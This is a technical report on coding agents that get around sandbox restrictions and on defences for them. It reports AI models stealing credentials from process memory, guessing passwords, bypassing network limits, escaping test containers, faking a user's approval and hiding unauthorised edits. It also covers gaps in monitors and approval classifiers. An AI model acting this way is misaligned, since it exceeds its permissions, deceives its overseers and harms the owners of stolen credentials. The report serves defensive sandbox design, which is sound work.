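Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug stopped it from working normally. The model sometimes searched for messaging or source-control credentials when it had none, or tried to start a job with looser permissions when its sandbox was too restrictive. A sandbox too restrictive for the task may therefore encourage the behavior it is meant to prevent, unless the agent can easily stop and ask.

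### How often this happened

Anthropic made the first early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026. Internal use led to a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions, and the process-data cases were only some of them. A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to the incidents and considers the final version greatly improved, but not fully free of the problem. The most common theme in staff feedback on the final version was that it kept trying when it should have waited for a person.

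Anthropic also ran an automated review of internal transcripts, which found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. This figure covers all kinds of restrictions. Anthropic gives no separate rate for attempts involving process memory, but it must be lower.

The figure is small partly because it is measured per completion rather than per session. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and a long coding session can contain hundreds. If every session had 200 completions and at most one attempt, a rate of 0.01% would mean an attempt in one session out of 50. The true rate is lower, but a company that runs thousands of sessions a day could still see such attempts regularly.

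The figure is also an average over all kinds of work. In most sessions the model presumably has the access it needs, and the rate could be much higher in sessions where it doesn't. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave its models tasks on a computer that showed a login screen, without giving them a password. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess the login in every trial, according to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded this, and it removed those tasks from future training. Guessing a password is different from reading another program's memory, but the experiment shows that a behavior can be rare in overall use and routine in a particular situation.

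Automated monitoring can also miss attempts, especially subtle ones. Anthropic notes that the attempts it detected in Mythos Preview were never subtle and often failed. The model may not have made subtle attempts, or monitoring may have missed them. In a separate test, an early version of the model was noticeably better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor flagging it.

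### Whether the model was pursuing the user's task

The incidents support Anthropic's view that the model was pursuing the user's task rather than a hidden goal. The model looked for credentials when it needed them for its work, and Anthropic's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-running deception.

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that the model had bypassed network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its assigned task, usually by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. Anthropic also compared the finished model with the version from before the later stages of training and found that overeager behavior had increased. The comparison is imperfect because it is hard to define how a model without that later training would normally behave as a coding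 agent. Anthropic traced some of the unwanted behavior to training data that had specifically reinforced it.

Anthropic's researchers also examined the model's internal activity during the session with the missing signing credentials. One method tracks patterns of activity that tend to appear with particular concepts, and another turns the network's internal state into a short description in words. While the model searched, patterns linked to security risks, unsafe code and persisting after failure were active. Neither method clearly showed that the model knew its actions were wrong, but both suggested that it registered them as risky. The researchers speculate that its drive to complete the task outweighed its assessment of the risk.

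The researchers then varied the strength of the unsafe-code pattern. When they weakened it, the model continued the task by ordinary means and didn't search for credentials. When they strengthened it, the model also searched less, but because it recognized the task as unsafe and refused. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that the pattern affects the model's behavior. But in some other situations, moderately strengthening a pattern of this type made the unwanted action more likely, so developers can't simply strengthen it as a safety measure.

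This evidence is limited because the researchers' labels for the patterns are interpretations and their detailed analysis covers only a small number of sessions. A hidden goal that had not yet affected the model's actions would be difficult to find with any of these methods. The model's own account of its work isn't fully reliable either, because in rare cases early versions concealed their actions. In one case, the model edited files without permission and made sure the edits wouldn't appear in the project's history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version.

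The cover-ups are consistent with Anthropic's explanation, because hiding a broken rule can help a model get its work accepted even if it has no other goal. That explanation seems the most likely on the available evidence.

Which remedies would help depends on the model's motive. If it takes credentials because it can't finish its task without them, giving it suitable access or rewarding it for stopping should make the behavior less common. Neither would do much if the model is pursuing a hidden goal. Whatever the motive, the owner has to replace a stolen credential, and a boundary that keeps credentials out of reach protects against the theft.

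### What the test before internal release missed

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic tested for alignment (whether a model acts as its developer intends) before letting staff use it as an agent. For 24 hours, only a small group had access while specialists ran about a dozen assessments. For example, they replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding work, and they tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which it refused to do even under pressure. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended letting staff use the model.

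The test didn't reveal the most concerning behavior, which appeared only later, when staff used the model under monitoring. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- The automated testing tools had difficulty simulating very long sessions, which were the ones that worried the company most.
- Restricting access to a small group also restricted the variety of work the model encountered.
- The short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures.
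- Many of the worst behaviors were rare, so finding them required a large number of transcripts.

If a behavior occurs independently in one completion out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 completions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading process memory was rarer than that, and testers would also have had to reproduce the conditions that led to it. A clean result from a short test is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't read process memory over months of use.

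Anthropic still considers the test worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with more evaluations inside the software that its agents actually use. It admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first released them to staff. They were less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributes their greater danger to Mythos Preview's abilities and to the wider access that staff gave it because it was usually reliable.

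### Later models

Anthropic's later system cards show that its models still try to get around restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, about as often as Mythos 5. The examples involved safety filters and network limits. In one case, an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after a service accidentally logged it out.

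The September card for Fable 5.1 again gives a figure below 0.01%, and Anthropic thinks the rate was probably lower than for Mythos 5. In one example, the model had to get a user's approval before a destructive operation, and it made up a quotation in which the user approved. Separately, an outside partner found that the model had used a flaw in a test sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated this low severity because the model didn't hide what it had done and changed nothing outside the test.

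None of the monitoring examples for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 shows a model reading another process's memory. That is mildly encouraging, but the examples are a selection, and the overall rates still combine process memory with other restrictions. Anthropic may have improved its models' training, tightened the environments they work in, or chosen different cases to describe. The figures also don't cover its newest models, which it announced in November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

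### Escapes that don't depend on a debugger

Debugging access is only one of the ways an agent can get out of a sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford in which models are told to break out of containers with deliberately added weaknesses. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on each of the 18 tasks. The benchmark tests what models can do when told to escape, whereas in the credential incidents a model acted without being asked. It also depends on known weaknesses. In a separate outside test described in the Mythos Preview card, an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

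In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached other organizations' real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment. Anthropic later found its own cases while reviewing records of past tests. Its models had got out more easily because someone had mistakenly left their test environment connected to the internet.

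Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's explanation for the credential searches is similar. The company later found a fourth incident and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search found no others as serious. But the first stage selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that only read another process on the same machine.

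## How coding agents protect their own helper processes

Mythos Preview could take credentials from memory only because a running program held them. On a developer's machine, the programs most likely to hold credentials are those that support the coding agent. The harness has a key or login for the model's API, and it may be able to run commands outside the sandbox. The network proxy may also hold keys, and an MCP server often has its own login for a service such as a database or issue tracker. These programs usually run under the same user ID as the agent's commands, so Linux's user ID comparison doesn't protect them.

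### Codex's process hardening

On 25 September 2025, OpenAI gave Codex an optional secure mode that blocks debuggers from attaching to it and prevents core dumps, because the Codex process could have sensitive information in memory, such as API keys (OpenAI, 2025). The developers acknowledged that "a user with root privileges can defeat these safeguards", so the mode offers no protection if the agent can become the administrator.

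Within days, OpenAI had moved the code into a component that its other programs could share. Before a program's main code starts, the component disables core dumps, blocks debuggers on Linux and macOS, and removes certain environment variables, according to OpenAI's *codex-process-hardening* (2025). Those variables affect which libraries the system loads into a program, so an attacker who controls them may be able to get code into a process without a debugger.

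OpenAI turned on the hardening for every release build on 30 September, according to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Debug builds, which programmers use while working on Codex itself, skipped it so that debuggers would still work. A programmer investigating a fault that appeared only in release builds had neither a debugger nor a core dump.

Removing the environment variables caused a more serious problem, because programs that Codex started no longer received them. Some developers need these variables to locate fast mathematics or graphics-card libraries, and without them a program might silently use a slower library. johnzfitch, who traced the fault, timed one calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the hardening and 0.239 seconds without it. Some work that normally ran on a graphics card became 100 to 300 times slower. The hardening ran before Codex had started most of its logging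 and gave no warning, which made the cause hard to find.

OpenAI's fix, merged on 9 January 2026, removed the hardening from the main Codex program but kept it in a separate proxy that holds an API key. The developers wrote that they had added the hardening because it "seemed like a prudent thing to do", not because of a known security problem. They expected to want a version for Codex that removed the variables from its own process but still passed them to the programs it started.

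Only the removal of variables had caused the slowdown, but the fix also took away the main program's protection against debuggers and core dumps. OpenAI could have kept those two protections by separating them from the removal of variables. Their loss matters more for commands that run outside Codex's Linux sandbox under the developer's account, because the sandbox has other ways of keeping commands inside it away from the harness.

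### Codex's Linux sandbox

OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes a sandbox that uses bubblewrap to put commands in their own user and process namespaces. The sandbox also mounts a fresh /proc, so a command can't see the harness or the developer's editor.

Some containers don't allow a program to mount a new /proc, so Codex has an option to skip this step. Sandboxed commands can probably then see the surrounding container's /proc, because Codex makes the existing filesystem readable by default. The separate user namespace should still prevent them from reading other programs' memory or initial environment variables. But Linux normally lets any user read the command line that started a process, and people sometimes put passwords there.

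Codex also applies a seccomp filter, mainly to control network access. In OpenAI's source code, the filter blocks the use of ptrace on any process. So an agent under this filter can't use an ordinary Linux debugger even on a test program it has just started, although doing so would give it no new access.

The blocked call returns a general permission error, the same one that Linux returns when Yama refuses an attach. A developer could easily blame Yama and lower ptrace_scope, which would weaken security on the rest of the machine without making the debugger work. When Codex restricts the network without using its proxy, the filter also blocks the calls a program needs to listen on a network port, so debuggers that take commands through a port won't work. The developer may then run the test outside the sandbox, giving it far more access than a debugger needs.

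Codex applies this filter only when it restricts the network or routes traffic through its managed proxy. If a developer gives commands full network access without the proxy, the commands run without the filter, including its block on ptrace. The namespaces still prevent commands from reaching the harness, but the developer may not expect a network setting to affect debugging.

#### The April 2026 change

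In managed proxy mode, Codex cuts commands off from the ordinary network and gives them a bridge to the proxy, with long-running helper processes carrying the traffic. Before 28 April 2026, these helpers were dumpable, and the filter allowed process_vm_readv and process_vm_writev, which read and write another process's memory. OpenAI wrote that another process with the same user ID could potentially inspect or change a helper's memory instead of using the bridge as intended, but it reported no attack.

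OpenAI changed the helpers to become non-dumpable before they handle traffic, and added the two memory calls to the filter's blocked list. One end of the bridge has to be inside the isolated network, where the agent's commands can connect to it. The process namespace therefore probably doesn't hide the helper at that end from the commands, which would explain why it needed its own protection.

The dumpable flag protects more than the filter does, because it also covers the memory file in /proc. The filter is still a useful backup, for example if a programmer later adds a helper and forgets to clear its flag. *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, a separate package that reuses Codex's sandbox code, blocks ptrace and both memory calls in its two filtered network modes. Like Codex, it has no filter when the network is fully open and no managed proxy is in use.

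Neither change stops a command from killing a helper process visible to it, though killing the bridge should leave the command with no network access. The changes also prevent the bridge's maintainers from using core dumps and ordinary debugging. A stalled or crashed helper may look like an ordinary network failure to the agent.

### Running the key-holding proxy under another account

Codex can also run on the machines that automatically build and test code. For this, OpenAI provides a small proxy, *codex-responses-api-proxy*, that adds the API key to one type of request to OpenAI's API and rejects everything else. The proxy is meant to run under a privileged account, so that an agent under an ordinary account can't inspect or alter it.

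The agent can't kill the proxy either, which is a problem when a job finishes and the proxy is no longer needed. OpenAI's solution is an optional shutdown request that an ordinary user can send. The proxy then stops itself, so the agent doesn't need permission to signal a privileged process.

A separate account doesn't help if the agent can become the administrator. OpenAI's *codex action* runs Codex in GitHub's automated jobs, where the default account can usually gain administrator rights, so it offers several safety settings. One removes the account's administrator rights, and another runs Codex under an account that never had them. A third puts Codex in a read-only sandbox with no direct network access, but read-only file access doesn't protect a secret in another process. About the API key, OpenAI warns that "Codex could read it if it can reach process memory".

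On GitHub's Windows machines, the only available setting removes no privileges, and OpenAI advises using it only with fully trusted prompts. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* also recommends running Codex as the last step of a job, because later steps could inherit its changes. When Codex runs without administrator rights, it can't install system packages or attach to the proxy, so someone debugging the proxy has to use the privileged account.

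### What Claude Code leaves outside its sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, and a developer can remove it by choosing full access. Codex's sandbox also covers built-in file operations, unlike Claude Code's.

Besides local MCP servers and hooks, Anthropic lists other helpers that run outside Claude Code's sandbox with the developer's full access, such as language servers that analyze code and a command that supplies an API key. Many of these couldn't do their jobs inside it, so the sandbox has to keep the commands it contains from reaching the helpers or changing how they start.

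Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the settings files that define hooks and MCP servers, even when those files are in the project the agent is editing. Otherwise, a command could add a helper that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. Blocking debuggers would not prevent this, because the command never touches a running process. Turning off the sandbox's file restrictions also removes this protection.

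Like Codex, Claude Code normally gives commands a fresh /proc on Linux and has a weaker mode for containers that don't allow one. The weaker mode uses the container's existing /proc, which exposes information about other processes. Anthropic recommends this mode only when the container already provides enough isolation. The container may well protect the host, but if the harness runs in the same container, the agent's commands can get information about the harness through /proc.

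When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside. A likely example is a debugger that can't attach to a process. Depending on the mode, the developer or a separate AI classifier decides whether to allow the retry. An existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so a developer who approved a debugger to avoid repeated prompts may have approved it to run outside the sandbox.

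Those decisions are not very reliable. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that its classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions. Many of the approved requests were presumably harmless, but people who approve almost everything are unlikely to examine each debugger command closely. Developers can turn the retry off. They can also make Claude Code exit if its sandbox can't start, instead of continuing without one as it does by default. On native Windows, it always runs commands unsandboxed.

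Debugging a helper process can give an agent a way out of its sandbox. On macOS, a developer can let sandboxed commands connect to programs listening on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a command could then use a debugger listening without a password to act outside the sandbox. Someone debugging an MCP server with such a debugger should close its port before letting an agent run with that setting. On Linux, each sandboxed command has its own local network, so it can't connect directly to a debugger on the host.

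Claude Code's cloud sessions also have a defense against ptrace in the relay that carries their web traffic, according to *The Upstream Proxy* by oldeucryptoboi.

### Keeping credentials where the agent can't reach them

Process hardening works only if the kernel's checks work and the agent doesn't gain administrator access. Keeping a credential out of every process the agent could reach relies on neither condition. It also helps prevent theft that doesn't involve a debugger.

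In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running a security exercise tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup instructions with an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Making the harness non-dumpable would not have prevented this, because the credentials were in a readable file. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic were reliable in such a case.

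An operating system's keyring, which stores passwords and keys in protected form, can replace such files. OpenAI (2026) keeps its employees' Codex and MCP logins in one. This protects the stored copy, but a program has to load the login into memory to use it, so the process still needs protection while it runs. OpenAI also lets some routine commands, such as those that view code reviews or read server logs, run outside the sandbox without approval. These commands may use the developer's logins, and even a command that only reads can return private data.

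Claude Code's placeholder system goes further, because sandboxed commands never receive the real key. The proxy has to decrypt a request to replace the placeholder, so it handles both the key and the contents of the traffic. That makes the proxy a more valuable target, although it runs outside the sandbox. Developers have to list the credentials they want to protect, since Anthropic supplies no defaults. If a developer asks Claude Code to hide only the secret part of a file and Claude Code can't find that part, the whole file stays readable by default.

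Placeholders make some software harder to test. Certain requests to Amazon's cloud service carry a signature that the proxy can't recalculate, so they fail. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a protected credential file instead of showing a version with a placeholder. An agent that sees a failed login may look for a bug in code that works.

Claude Cowork separates the agent's code from the user's credentials more fully by keeping the credentials in the host's keychain. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts for one session. If the agent became the virtual machine's administrator, it could take this token from memory, but it wouldn't find a copy of the user's own login. Anyone who stole the token could use its permissions until it expired or was revoked. Revoking it doesn't affect the user's login, so the theft is much easier to recover from.

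The model can still misuse helpers outside the virtual machine through their normal functions. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes permission rules that the application enforces on the harness's file and web tools and on local MCP servers from plugins. Even if the agent's debugger can't reach an MCP server's database password, the model can still use the server to delete a record, so the server's own permissions have to limit what the model can do through it.

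This separation makes the harness easier to debug than process hardening does. Developers can attach a debugger on the host, because the harness doesn't have to refuse debuggers to be safe from code in the virtual machine. But the agent can't attach to a faulty MCP server on the host to help repair it, and when a fault involves both sides, the developer has to compare evidence from two systems.

Cowork's code may no longer run on the user's computer. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that the sandbox has run on Anthropic's servers by default since July 2026, though existing desktop deployments can still run it locally. If the agent's code escaped the virtual machine on a server, that alone would not put it on the same computer as the user's keychain.

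## Ways to let an agent debug without opening the sandbox

The safeguards that keep an agent away from its helper programs also prevent it from debugging them. Some, such as Codex's filter, block ordinary debuggers even on the agent's own test programs. How much this matters depends on how much a debugger helps an agent.

### What a debugger adds

In early work, a model used the debugger while assisting a person. *ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) let a programmer ask a question, such as why a variable was empty, and the model ran debugger commands to find the answer. On 22 faulty programs written by students, one question produced a usable fix 67% of the time, and a follow-up question raised this to 85%. The model diagnosed nearly twice as many errors when it could run commands as when it received only a detailed report of the program's state.

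*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere, then tested agents that worked alone on about 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. The basic agent could read files, rewrite code and run the tests. A second agent also had pdb, Python's standard debugger, and a third received pdb only after five attempts at a fix. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, the basic agent solved 37.2% of the tasks, the agent with pdb from the start solved 48.4%, and the agent that received it later solved 52.1%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with pdb from the start, falling from 19.1% to 17.2%.

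The basic agent in that study had no shell so, unlike most coding agents, it couldn't easily write a short script to check a value. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared a shell with pdb on 500 SWE-bench tasks, using two open-weight models and running each agent three times. Both models solved 56.7% of the tasks with a shell. With pdb instead, they solved 49.6% and 40.3%. With both tools, they solved 58.1% and 57.9%, hardly better than with the shell alone.

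Newer models may need a debugger even less. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted single-line faults in short programs and asked three recent models to find them. Even after the researchers rewrote the programs to make them harder to recognize, the models found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults just by reading the code. When the models could also run the program or step through it in a debugger, they used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs. Two of them improved by more than a percentage point, mostly by running the program. But these programs were short and came with precise descriptions, so the result may not apply to a large server that fails once a day.

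The strongest evidence for debuggers comes from C and C++, where a program can damage its own memory long before it crashes. In *DebugHarness*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 200 real security flaws in such programs. It fixed 77.0% without a debugger, 82.0% with the GNU debugger GDB, and 89.5% when it could also replay a recorded run and use tools for inspecting memory. The gain from GDB alone is small and may be partly due to chance. The extra tools helped most with programs that used memory after releasing it. The debugger occasionally misled the agent, and the agent fixed five flaws only when it had no debugger, mostly because compiler optimization had made the debugging information unreliable.

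Ordinary debuggers are also awkward for agents to use, because each command requires another response from the model and may reveal only one value. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made 29 exchanges with pdb without clear progress. The paper replaces line-by-line commands with a record of each function call, including its arguments, changes to its variables and its result. Adding this to two existing agents increased the number of tasks they solved by 6.2% to 18.5%.

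The debuggers in these studies also need different permissions. Python's debugger normally runs inside the program it is debugging, so it doesn't need ptrace, but GDB does. The Python results therefore don't justify loosening Yama's restrictions or granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE. For most Python work, it seems sensible to start with a shell, the tests and Python's own debugger. The case for allowing ptrace is much stronger when an agent is working on memory errors in C or C++.

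### Five grants, from narrow to broad

The table orders five kinds of access by how much they let an agent do. The order would be different if it were based on how much they reveal. For example, a core dump from a server with a real password can expose more than full control of a virtual machine that contains no secrets.

| Grant | Useful for | What the agent can reach | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
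| Read a core dump | Crashes and snapshots of hung programs | One process's memory at one moment | Secrets in the file |
| Replay a recorded run | Rare faults, or causes long before the crash | The process's memory throughout the recording | Secrets from the entire run |
| Start a program under the debugger | Faults the agent can reproduce | A new program inside the sandbox | Secrets supplied to that program |
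| Attach to the agent's own processes | Servers that are already running | Programs started inside the sandbox | Treating an outside program as the agent's own |
| Trace everything in a disposable virtual machine | Faults across several users or system services | Everything in the virtual machine | Secrets and network access placed there |

#### Reading a core dump

A core dump lets an agent see which function crashed, which functions had called it and what their variables contained. The agent can read the dump after the process has ended, so it can't use the process's permissions or open connections. A developer can also save a dump from a program that has hung.

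The agent may not need the full dump. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could improve crash reports, which are much shorter than dumps. The first suggested fault location was correct 40.2% to 43.1% of the time with the improved reports, compared with 10.6% with the existing ones. A harness could use a tool outside the sandbox to extract the sequence of function calls from a dump and give the agent only that.

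A full dump is risky mainly because it may contain passwords, customers' data and the environment variables the program started with. If the agent prints part of the dump, the text also goes to the company that runs the model. A program can mark areas of memory for Linux to leave out of its dumps, but this is easy to get wrong because a password may have been copied elsewhere. Reproducing the crash with a fake password is safer. The harness should also delete the dump when the work is finished, since the file will otherwise remain after the process exits.

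#### Replaying a recorded run

A program called rr records a run on Linux so that a debugger can replay it exactly, forward or backward. This helps when the original mistake happened long before the crash, because an agent that steps too far in an ordinary debugger may have to start again. Sun and colleagues give the example of mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language, which crashed when it used an outdated cache entry. The function that should have cleared the entry had finished earlier and didn't appear in the crash report. An agent can find that function by following the entry backward.

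*OmniLink* (2026), which tests concurrent programs, uses rr to replay and examine failures that depend on timing. The replay repeats every system call result and every switch between threads, so a developer can inspect details that the original logs missed. rr can't reproduce some faults caused by the order in which processors make memory changes visible to each other.

A replay is safer than a live process because the program receives recorded responses and doesn't contact the database again. But the recording may contain more secrets than a core dump. For example, it would include a password that the program read and erased before crashing, which the dump might not. The best protection is to make the recording with fake credentials and invented data.

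Replay only works if someone starts recording before the fault occurs, so it can't help with a server that has already hung. It also needs ptrace and the processor's performance counters, so it won't work in gVisor or Codex's filtered sandbox. The agent should run the replay inside a sandbox, because the debugger can usually run scripts and shell commands.

#### Starting a program under the debugger

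If the agent can reproduce a fault, the simplest approach is to start the program under a debugger inside the sandbox, so that the program has the same limits as the agent's other commands. This works at Yama levels 0 and 1 without CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

Starting the server under the debugger also works for many hangs. The agent can let the server run normally and pause it once it stops responding. However, the server may run more slowly under the debugger, and a fault that depends on precise timing may disappear.

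The agent can read anything the program receives, so the developer should supply test credentials. If a harness adds a production password to the program's environment at launch, the agent can read it, just as it could by attaching a debugger to the running program.

#### Attaching only to the agent's own processes

Some faults appear only after a server has been running for hours. Restarting the server would lose the evidence, so the agent needs to attach a debugger to the running process. The harness can allow this by keeping all the agent's commands in one process namespace and one Landlock domain for the whole session. The debugger can then reach programs the agent started earlier, but not the developer's programs.

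At level 1, Yama may still block the debugger unless the server makes an exception for it. A test version of the server can make that exception in its own code, which is better than granting CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

The harness must define "the agent's own processes" as those that started inside the sandbox. A matching user ID isn't enough. Nor is it enough that the agent requested the launch, since the harness may have started the program outside the sandbox.

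#### Full tracing in a disposable virtual machine

An agent may need administrator rights to debug a service that changes user accounts, or a fault that involves several system programs. It can have those rights in a disposable virtual machine without getting access to the host's processes, but everything inside the machine should count as available to the agent.

Developers therefore have to control what they put in the sandbox. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, which uses containers, secrets are available during setup and removed before the agent starts work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. That works for a password needed to download a private package, but a server that needs a password while running should get one that works only on a test database.

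The virtual machine's network access needs similar care. After the Cowork incident, in which Claude could upload files to an attacker's account, Anthropic concluded that approving a site effectively grants every function the site offers. An agent with full tracing might find a secret in memory and send it out through an approved site. Deleting the virtual machine afterward removes altered programs and leftover files, but it can't recover data that was already sent out.

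The harness's own login should also stay outside. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

### A debugger service with a fixed list of commands

A harness can also keep the debugger outside the sandbox and let the agent send it requests. The harness might let the agent ask where each thread is waiting, for example, but not read arbitrary memory. This is useful when the target holds a secret that the developer can't remove.

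Such a service is hard to restrict by listing permitted debugger commands, because many commands accept code. Yuan and colleagues note that pdb can run arbitrary Python in the context of any active function. The debugging agent in *InspectCoder* (2025) experiments on a paused program. Xiang and colleagues designed an interface with only a few commands, but one of them runs code that the agent supplies. Even a short list of permitted commands can therefore let an agent do nearly everything the target process can do.

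Even displaying a variable may run code. Python objects can define how they appear as text, and a debugger may call that code to print them. Other debuggers load scripts that format complicated values. The agent may have written some of this code as part of its ordinary work on the project, so the service can't assume that a print command only reads data.

Levin and colleagues addressed part of this problem in ChatDBG. For Python, the tool lets the model's commands call only functions on a list that the user can change. For languages such as C and C++, where it is harder to establish what a function does, it rejects every command that calls a function. The user can turn these checks off when the program is already isolated. The checks can also block useful functions, such as one a programmer wrote specifically to display a complicated data structure.

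Blocking function calls also doesn't protect a password stored in an ordinary variable, so the service has to limit what the agent can read as well as what it can run. A better design would offer a few predefined reports and accept no debugger commands. One report might list each thread's current function and line number, leaving out the values of arguments and variables. The harness would choose the process, so the agent couldn't substitute another process number.

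The service should run where the agent can't inspect or kill it, with no network access and only the credentials it needs. It will read files the agent has built, and a malformed file might exploit a flaw in the debugger, so the service should use trusted debugging scripts and ignore any that come with the project.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) suggests another way to divide the work. One agent uses a debugger and writes a structured diagnosis covering the suspected location, how the failure spread and a possible fix. Another agent uses the diagnosis to change the code. This division was meant to improve repairs, but it could also mean that only one of the agents needs debugging access. It would not fully protect a secret, because the diagnosis includes evidence from the running program and might quote the secret.

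### Human and automatic approval

If a developer has to approve every debugger command, the prompts soon become a nuisance. When Daxerer and colleagues told models to gather evidence with their tools, one model averaged 12.5 debugger actions per run, even on short programs. Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. Adding a sandbox to Claude Code reduced the prompts by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking.

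Experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more. Interrupting may work well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it protects secrets poorly because one command can display a password before anyone has time to react.

A single request for the whole debugging session would give the developer a more useful choice than a prompt like "Allow GDB?", which gives almost no information about the risk. The request should name the process, describe the access, state when the access ends, and mention any credentials the process is known to hold.

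Automatic review can further reduce the number of prompts. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real examples, according to the blog gu-log (2026). With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its first stage alone missed fewer overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

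The classifier's 17% miss rate is too high for it to protect a valuable password. If an agent made three different attempts and the classifier's mistakes were independent, at least one attempt would get through about 43% of the time. The mistakes are probably not independent, so this is a rough guide. The classifier is still useful as a second check behind a boundary that makes the password unreachable.

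Products also differ in which actions they review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier checks each tool call for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex checks for attempts to find credentials, among other things, but only when an action already needs approval. Actions inside the sandbox continue without this review, so if a process with a real password is visible there, an attempt to inspect it may never reach the reviewer.

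Developers can also write rules that approve particular commands in advance. OpenAI publishes examples from its own setup. One rule, which OpenAI says is for debugging, lets Codex list and describe resources and read logs in Kubernetes, a system for running groups of containers. The rule matches the beginning of a command, so Codex doesn't need separate approval for each resource.

Commands that only read are much safer than commands that restart or delete a service. But Kubernetes also stores passwords as resources, and the command for listing resources can retrieve them if the developer's account has permission. The agent should therefore debug from an account that can't read stored secrets, or be allowed to read only the specific resources it needs. Rules that allow commands based on their first words work especially badly for a general debugger, because those words give little indication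 of what the command will do.

### Logging debugger use

Logs can help a team find out whether it granted more debugging access than necessary. Yama records many refused attempts to attach but not successful ones, so the harness or debugger service has to record those itself. A useful entry would include the target, the request, who approved it and when access ended.

OpenAI can export Codex's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions to a company's logging system. OpenAI's security team combines these with alerts from the computer running Codex. An alert may show that Codex started an unusual process, while the exported log shows the task it was working on. An AI system makes a first assessment and passes its analysis to the team.

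This helps distinguish a planned debugging session from an agent's search for credentials. It doesn't stop the first theft, and it may not reveal a later one. Anthropic points out that when an agent sends data out through an authorized service, the log may show only an ordinary successful request.

Detailed logs are another risk because debugger output can contain the same secrets as the process. A service that returns only function names and line numbers can safely log its full replies. If the agent has broader access, a team might record only the commands in its main log and store the output separately, with tighter permissions and a short retention period. The agent shouldn't be able to edit either log.

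### An example: finding why a test server hangs

Suppose a developer starts a web server outside the agent's sandbox, and it stops responding after about 20 minutes of automated testing. The server holds the password to the team's shared test database. The agent needs to find the cause of the failure, but the sandbox is supposed to keep the agent from getting the password.

The best main permission to give the agent here is to start a separate copy of the server under a debugger, inside the sandbox, with a disposable database. Before that, the agent should get one limited report from the hung server, because restarting that server would destroy the evidence.

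#### Getting evidence from the hung server

The harness requests each thread's current function and line number, along with the functions that called it, from a debugger service. The developer approves only this report for this server. Pausing the server briefly to collect the report does little harm because the server has already stopped responding.

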